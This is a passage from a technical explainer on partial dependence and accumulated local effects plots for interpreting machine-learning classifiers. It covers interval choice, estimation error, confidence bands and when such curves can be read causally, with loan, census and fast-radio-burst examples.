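where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. The PDP for x₂ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve rises from 0.14 at x₂ = 40 to 0.86 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of −0.9, it falls from 0.86 to 0.14. This is a reason to prefer partial dependence for describing the formula alone, but the PDP isn't independent of the data either. Its slope is −0.5 plus 0.1 times the average of x₁, so a population with a different average would have a different slope.

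Grömping also separates two objections to partial dependence. The first is that some altered rows are implausible, and the second is that flexible models often predict poorly for such rows. Grömping considers the second more important, but it doesn't apply to a model with a correct formula, which can extrapolate well.

When features are independent, the PD and ALE curves have the same shape, so the choice between them matters mainly when features are correlated. For a flexible classifier with strongly correlated numeric features, ALE is a sensible default. But an ALE curve has no meaningful overall level, so a lender who wants the expected number of defaults if every income were 20 needs partial dependence. The lender then has to trust the model's predictions for rows with income changed to 20.

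### Choosing the intervals

An ALE curve can depend heavily on the interval boundaries. In the loan example, the three intervals gave a drop of 0.2. With two intervals of equal width, 20 to 45 and 45 to 70, applicants A, B and C cross the threshold, and the drop is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. With a single interval from 20 to 70, all six cross it and the drop is 0.3, the same as for partial dependence. Wide intervals therefore bring back the unrealistic rows that ALE is meant to avoid.

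Very narrow intervals contain too few rows. Apley's manual for the R package, *Package 'ALEPlot'*, gives a default of 40 intervals, which leaves only five rows in each if the dataset has 200. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that the resulting sampling variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of intervals divided by the number of rows. Intervals of equal width can also be empty. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) vary the widths automatically to balance the problems of narrow and wide intervals. Without such a method, an analyst can redraw the curve with half and twice as many intervals and distrust any bend that appears in only one version.

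A 0/1 feature allows only one interval, from 0 to 1, which contains every row, so the ALE difference equals the PD difference. ALE is therefore no improvement for the two correlated 0/1 features in the previous section, or for a single indicator column from a one-hot block, where it creates the same applicants who both rent and own. ALE doesn't help with class-label inputs either. If the table contains one copy of each row per class and the probabilities sum to 1, all copies of a row fall in the same interval and their differences cancel, so the curve for every ordinary feature is flat.

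### Putting categories in order

ALE adds up changes from left to right, so it needs the categories in some order. As Wright and colleagues note, most categorical features have no natural one. Apley's code for the package, *R/ALEPlot.R*, orders categories by how similar their rows are in all the other features:

1. For each pair of categories and each other feature, compute a distance between 0 and 1. For a numeric feature, this is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the share of rows at or below each value). For a categorical feature, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares.
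2. Add up the distances over all the other features.
3. Place the categories along a line so that the gaps between them match the total distances as closely as possible, and read off the order.

Suppose the only other feature is whether an applicant works or is retired, and 90% of renters, 40% of owners and 95% of mortgage holders work. The distances are 0.50 between renters and owners, 0.05 between renters and mortgage holders and 0.55 between owners and mortgage holders, so the order is own, rent, mortgage. The code calculates the first step by switching owners to renting and renters to owning, then averaging the effects of moving from owning to renting. It calculates the second step in the same way for renters and mortgage holders.

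Neighbouring categories have similar rows, so these switches create fewer unrealistic cases than switching everyone to every category. However, the difference between the bars for owners and mortgage holders is the sum of two steps, and no applicant moves directly between them. If home status interacts with other features, a different category order can change the bar heights. The order depends on every column in the table, so adding a column that the model ignores could change the plot. With only two categories, the order doesn't matter, and the result again equals the PD difference.

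### Hidden interactions and long stretches

As with partial dependence, opposite effects can cancel out when ALE averages them. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the slope for X₂ was −5 for about half the rows and +5 for the rest, so the average local effect is near zero in every interval and the ALE curve is nearly flat.

The individual differences from step 2 can reveal the problem. Heiß and colleagues explain that when a feature's value is fixed, any variation in its local effects must come from interactions. For example, if the output is x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the local effect of x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, which varies between rows with the same x₁ only because of the interaction. RHALE therefore reports the standard deviation of the local effects as well as their average.

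A two-feature ALE plot shows the interaction between the features without the effects shown in their single-feature curves. In the census example, the pair plot for age and weekly hours falls by 0.5 in log-odds for 75-year-olds as hours rise from 35 to 80. Adding the single-feature curve for hours turns this fall into a rise of about 0.6. Someone who read the pair plot like a two-feature PDP would wrongly conclude that the model predicts a lower chance of a high income for 75-year-olds who work longer hours.

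When features are strongly correlated, different rows determine different parts of an ALE curve, so the change over a long stretch may not describe the effect on anyone. In the x₁·x₂ example with a correlation of 0.9, the curve rises by 1.8 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. People who start at 0 have an average x₂ of 0, so moving them to 2 leaves their log-odds unchanged on average. People who start at 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8, so moving them down to 0 lowers their log-odds by 3.6 on average. The slope at each point is still the average local effect for the people there, so an ALE curve is best read over short distances.

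### Curves within subgroups

Another remedy is to divide the data into groups in which the plotted feature is nearly independent of the others, then compute partial dependence within each group. Grömping's stratified PD plot does this for pairs of features. According to Grömping, it is particularly useful for showing interactions between correlated features and can also reduce distortion in the single-feature curve.

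The loan data can be split by debt. For A and B, who owe more than 10, the income curve is flat at 0.6 from 20 to 25. For the other four, it falls from 0.3 at an income of 28 to 0.1 at 50 and above. If each curve covers only the incomes recorded in its group, no altered row combines a high income with a large debt. The plot then shows that the data contain no information about how such applicants would fare. Extending both curves across the whole income range would bring back the extrapolation.

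Suitable groups are harder to find when many features are correlated. An analyst can train a small decision tree to predict the plotted feature from the others and use its leaves as groups. Regional methods such as REPID instead choose groups in which the ICE curves are similar, so the features in a group may still be correlated. Smaller groups reduce the correlation but give shorter curves based on fewer rows.

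### Recent refinements

Chang and Chang's method, A2D2E, estimates the same curve as ALE, but instead of comparing two points per row, it runs the model at every corner of a small cube around the row. To get the local effect, it subtracts the average output at the corners where the feature is lower from the average at the corners where it is higher, then divides the difference by the cube's width. Averaging over more points reduces the noise. In simulations, A2D2E was more accurate than ALE, especially when features were highly correlated.

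A2D2E needs many predictions because a cube in p dimensions has 2^p corners. The census model's 12 features would require 4,096 predictions per row instead of two. The corners can also be farther from the data than ALE's points. With 12 features on the same scale and a cube as wide as an interval, each corner is about 1.7 interval widths from the row. The cube also shifts 0/1 columns to fractions, so A2D2E suits models with a few numeric features better than classifiers with one-hot inputs.

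SAILS adds information about interactions by modeling a feature's local effects as a sum of curves for the other features. It fits these curves separately in each interval, then compares them across intervals. If a curve stays the same, the interaction changes the plotted feature's slope by the same amount in every interval, and one line can display it. If only the curve's size changes, one line can still show its shape. Other interactions need a separate line for each interval. Strong correlation can shift the curves between intervals and cause SAILS to misclassify an interaction.

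Zhu and Apley use local effects to rank features by importance. They accumulate these effects separately along many paths through the data, instead of averaging them first, and score each feature by the variance of the resulting curves. Effects that would cancel in an ordinary ALE plot therefore still contribute to the score. In their tests, the rankings were similar to those from standard methods when the model extrapolated well and more reliable when it didn't. An analyst could use the score to choose which features to plot, without relying on the unrealistic shuffled rows used to calculate permutation importance.

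## What a curve can say about the world: estimation error and cause

In the loan example, partial dependence falls from 0.40 at an income of 20 to 0.10 at an income of 50. A lender could read this as a claim about the model, that its average output falls by 0.30 when software changes every income in the data from 20 to 50. The lender could also read it as a claim about the population, that people with high incomes default less often than people with low incomes and similar debts, or as a claim about an intervention, that fewer applicants would default if their incomes rose.

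Calculating a partial dependence curve is enough to support a claim about the model. A claim about the population also requires a model that is close to the truth, and a claim about an intervention requires assumptions about what causes what. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes an algorithm that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Such patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put these patients' lives at risk.

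### Four sources of error

Checking a claim about the population requires a true curve to compare with the plot. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines this curve by applying the usual formula to the true function instead of the fitted model. For a classifier, the true function gives the actual share of cases in the class for each combination of features. That share is undefined for combinations that never occur, so there may be no true curve to estimate when features are strongly correlated.

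In their paper on error sources, Heiß and colleagues divide the gap between the plotted curve and the true one into four parts. At any value of the feature,

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance,

where the expectation covers repeated draws of both the training data and the rows used for the plot.

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training samples. It can cancel out within a curve. If a model's probabilities are 0.1 too high for half the rows and 0.1 too low for the rest, their average is correct. Molnar and colleagues prove that if a learning method gives the right output on average for every combination of features, its PD curves are right on average too. A classifier can meet this condition for probabilities but not for log-odds. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, and the model returns 0.1 or 0.3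 equally often, depending on the training sample. The average probability is correct, but the average log-odds are −1.52 instead of −1.39.

Computing a plot on the rows used to train the model can introduce estimation bias. Partial dependence has no estimation bias when computed on rows not used in training. ALE curves can have additional estimation bias from empty or wide intervals.

Model variance measures how much the curve would change if the analyst drew a new training sample and trained the model again. Estimation variance comes from plotting with n rows instead of the whole population. Each height of the curve is an average of n ICE values, so

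estimation variance = (variance of the ICE values at that point) / n.

If the ICE values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the plot uses 100 rows, the standard error is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. With 10,000 rows, it is 0.003. But the extra rows don't reduce model variance. If the curve varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard deviation falls only from 0.058 to 0.050.

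The standard error for the six loan applicants is 0.06 at an income of 20. It is zero at 50 because the model returns 0.1 for all of them. But for applicants A and B, that output is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong.

### Which rows to use for the plot

Analysts disagree about whether to plot with training data or held-out data. Training data usually provide more rows, but a model that has overfitted may behave differently on them. Heiß and colleagues compared both options, along with cross-validation, in a simulation with three formulas as the truth:

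- x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features
- 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, with independent features
- a physics formula for the interference of two waves, also with independent features

Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, random noise in the outcome and two extra features with no effect. The two types of model were XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a sum of smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. The researchers tuned one version of each for accuracy and deliberately overfit another.

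The first option used all the rows for both training and plotting. The held-out option used 80% of the rows for training and the other 20% for plotting. The cross-validation option divided the rows into five parts and trained five models, each without one of the parts. It then used the part each model hadn't been trained on to plot that model's curve, and averaged the five curves. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times with new data.

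The table gives the average squared error of the curve for x₁ in the first formula, for the tuned models and 1,250 rows.

| Model and curve | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth functions, PD | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Boosted trees, PD | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Smooth functions, ALE | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Boosted trees, ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

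For partial dependence, the type of model mattered far more than the choice of rows. The true PD curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. The boosted trees typically missed it by about 0.5, and the smooth functions by less than 0.1. With held-out rows, bias accounted for 96% of the boosted trees' squared error, and for 98% when the dataset had 10,000 rows. This bias probably comes from extrapolation, given the correlation of 0.9. The boosted trees' ALE curves were much more accurate, although their error almost tripled when the plot used the smaller held-out set.

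Plotting with training rows added hardly any bias, even for the models that overfitted. Cross-validation helped those models by averaging out differences between training samples, which reduced the variance of the overfitted trees' PD curve for x₂ from 0.23 to 0.13.

For the second formula, the researchers also separated the two kinds of variance. With 1,250 training rows, the overfitted trees' PD curve for x₁ had a total variance of 0.086, of which 0.003 was estimation variance. When the held-out set had a fifth as many rows, estimation variance was five times as large, as the formula predicts.

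Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are usually safe to plot with, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may have overfitted. But their simulation used only numeric outcomes, so it didn't test classifiers. The formula for estimation variance also applies to probabilities and log-odds, but the finding about training rows may not. For example, a random forest with fully grown trees often returns probabilities close to 0 or 1 for its training rows and less extreme ones for new rows. For a classifier, the curves drawn from training rows and from new rows are worth comparing.

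The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* holds out no patients for testing when it fits the model behind its heart disease plots. This may do little harm to the curves, but it leaves no way to check how well the model predicts for new patients. The guide therefore tells readers not to draw clinical conclusions from its examples.

### Confidence bands

Molnar and colleagues describe two kinds of confidence band, one of which treats the model as fixed and covers only estimation variance. For the loan curve, this 95% band would be 0.40 ± 0.16 at an income of 20 and 0.10 ± 0 at 50. They warn that the band shrinks as the number of plotting rows grows, which can give a false sense of confidence.

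The other band includes model variance. The analyst trains the model about 15 times on random samples of the data, draws a curve each time with the rows left out, and averages the curves. At each point, the variance of the average is

(1/m + n₂/n₁) × (sample variance of the m curves),

where m is the number of models, and each model uses n₁ rows for training and n₂ for plotting. The term n₂/n₁ is a correction for the fact that the models share much of their data, which makes their curves more alike than curves from separate samples would be. Suppose 15 curves have a standard deviation of 0.04 at some point, and each model trained on 63% of the rows. The standard error is 0.010 without the correction and 0.032 with it.

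Molnar and colleagues tested these bands in simulations with numeric outcomes. A 95% band should contain the average curve over all possible training samples 95% of the time. The bands did so only 33% to 59% of the time without the correction, and 80% to 98% of the time with it. As the number of models rose from 2 to 30, the bands became narrower but less reliable, because the extra models added no new data. The bands hardly narrowed beyond about 20 models.

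Leaving out estimation variance can be just as harmful. When the researchers fitted a linear model to data generated by a linear formula, bands based only on uncertainty about the coefficients had coverage of about 35%.

Neither band includes bias. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues, with held-out rows, the tuned boosted trees' PD curve for x₁ had a typical bias of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so a 95% band would have missed the true curve over much of its length.

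Molnar and colleagues also applied their method to a random forest classifier that predicts heart disease from the records of 918 patients. They plotted the conditional average for age, not partial dependence. The curve from a single forest had a bump at around age 50. The average of 15 forests was smoother there and had a wider band, so the bump probably came partly from the particular training sample. Both curves rose steeply around age 55.

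### When partial dependence is a causal effect

In causal inference, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] stands for the average outcome if someone set the feature to x_S for everybody. For default, coded as 0 or 1, this is the share of people who would default. Zhao and Hastie point out that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as the "back-door adjustment" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality:

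E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ P(Y = 1 | x_S, X_C) ], with the expectation taken over X_C.

If the model's output equals the true probability on the right, partial dependence is the effect of the intervention. Pearl's equation holds under two conditions:

1. None of the complement features is a consequence of the chosen feature.
2. The complement features block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links between the chosen feature and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into the chosen feature.

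*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that the second condition is met when no unmeasured cause affects both the feature and the outcome. For example, if stable jobs raise incomes and also prevent defaults, a model without a feature for job stability will exaggerate the effect of income.

Adding a feature can also bias the curve. Suppose a credit rating depends on education and health, education raises income, and poor health leads to defaults. Even if education and health are unrelated overall, people with little education and a good rating are likely to be healthy, because good health would help explain their rating. A model that includes income and the rating, but neither education nor health, will therefore make low incomes look safer than they are. Adding either education or health removes this bias.

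In *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, a talk on Apley and Zhu's paper, Zhao (2024) adds that the formula requires overlap, meaning that people with any given set of complement features must have some chance of each value of the chosen feature. Correlated features often violate this, so their plots depend on extrapolation. Zhao also notes that hidden common causes can't affect a claim about the model itself, because its output depends only on its inputs.

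### The same curve under two causal stories

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have low incomes and half have high incomes. Of the low-income applicants, 80% have large debts, compared with 20% of the high-income applicants. The default rate is 50% for people with large debts and 10% for everyone else, whatever their income. A model that learns these rates exactly has a flat income curve at 0.30, because overwriting income doesn't change any applicant's recorded debt.

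If people borrow because their incomes are low, income affects default through debt. If everyone had a low income, 80% would have large debts and the default rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, compared with 0.18 if everyone had a high income. The flat curve misses this effect because its formula doesn't change debt when income changes. An ALE curve would be flat for the same reason.

But suppose debt affects income instead, because employers check credit records and turn away people with large debts. Debt is then a common cause of low income and default. Raising incomes would leave the default rate at 0.30, so the flat curve is correct. Removing debt from the model would produce a curve that falls from 0.42 to 0.18, which is right if income drives debt but wrong here. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so the lender needs outside knowledge to tell which one is true.

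Zhao and Hastie found a similar contrast in the Boston housing data. In a scatter plot, house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In a random forest's ICE plot and PDP, they fall with distance, but the fall is substantial only very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay more for a central location if everything else is equal, but that central districts have drawbacks, such as crime, that lower prices. They take the scatter plot to show the total effect of distance, assuming that none of the other features determines where an area is.

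For air pollution, they interpret the PDP causally, because pollution is unlikely to cause the other features. Prices seem to react little until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then drop. They leave open whether pollution or some unmeasured difference between the areas causes the drop. They think a PDP can suggest causal hypotheses, but that testing them requires an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

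### Letting the other features respond

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose changing the other features along with the chosen one. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, with an equation for each one that depends on others. In their example, parental income P ranges from 0 to 1.5, school funding is F = 2P³ + noise, and graduates' starting salary is S = F − P² + noise. A black-box model predicts S from P and F. To draw what they call a total dependence plot, the software takes these steps:

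1. Work out each row's noise from its recorded values. If P is 0.5 and F is 0.35, the equation gives 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so the noise is 0.10.
2. Set P to a new value, such as 1.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on P, keeping the same noise. F becomes 2 + 0.10 = 2.10.
4. Run the black-box model on the new rows and average its outputs.

A PDP would instead combine a P of 1 with the recorded F of 0.35. Loftus and colleagues show that the PDP is a special case of their method, the natural direct dependence plot, which includes only the effect that doesn't pass through other features. A PDP can slope in the opposite direction from a plot that lets funding respond to P. Under the true equations, raising P from 0 to 1.5 lowers the salary by 2.25 if funding stays fixed, but raises it by 4.5 if funding responds.

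They also trained a random forest on data from these equations. Its PDP was misleading even about the direct effect, since the curve rose with parental income although the true direct effect is negative. Income and funding are closely related in these data, so the forest may have attributed part of funding's effect to income.

The method can't determine which causal model is correct. In the lending example, the total dependence curve falls from 0.42 to 0.18 if the analyst assumes that income affects debt, but is flat if the analyst assumes the reverse. Drawing both curves would at least show how much the result depends on the assumption. Both curves describe the black-box model's output, so a claim about real defaults still requires an accurate model and no hidden common causes.

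### A classifier of fast radio bursts

Fast radio bursts are very short flashes of radio waves, most of them from other galaxies. Astronomers have detected many bursts from some sources but only one from most. In *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts*, Arni, Blanco and Prabhu (2025) trained a neural network on 570 bursts to recognise those from repeating sources. The network compresses 17 inputs into 16 latent variables, internal quantities that it learns during training. A classifier then uses these to predict the probability that the source repeats.

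The PDPs by Arni and colleagues vary one latent variable from −3 to 3 and leave the other 15 as they are. Eight of the variables change the average probability by more than 0.1, and the largest change is 0.19. To interpret a latent variable, the researchers label it with the two inputs that correlate with it most strongly. The most influential variable has the labels spectral running and spectral index, which describe how a burst's brightness varies with frequency. The researchers use a decoder, which converts latent variables back into inputs, to plot how these two inputs change as the variable goes from −3 to 3.

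The plots show how the model's output responds to each latent variable. They don't show the effect of the spectral index itself. Each latent variable can depend on all 17 inputs, and the spectral index appears in the labels of four of the eight influential latent variables, so changing a burst's index could shift several of them at once. Making a PDP for the index would require changing the input and rerunning the whole network. The index enters as two columns, an upper and a lower bound, which would have to change together.

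The evidence for a claim about the population is weaker. Confidence bands would require retraining the network, but latent variables with the same number may not represent the same thing in different networks, so there is no obvious way to average their curves. Some training labels may also be wrong, because a source with only one detected burst could still repeat.

The data don't support a causal claim. One of the influential latent variables correlates most strongly with a measure of how much ionised gas a burst crossed outside the Milky Way, which indicates the burst's distance. Arni and colleagues think repeaters look closer mainly because repeated bursts are easier to detect from nearby sources. The variable's partial dependence curve may therefore reflect how astronomers find repeaters rather than what makes a source repeat.
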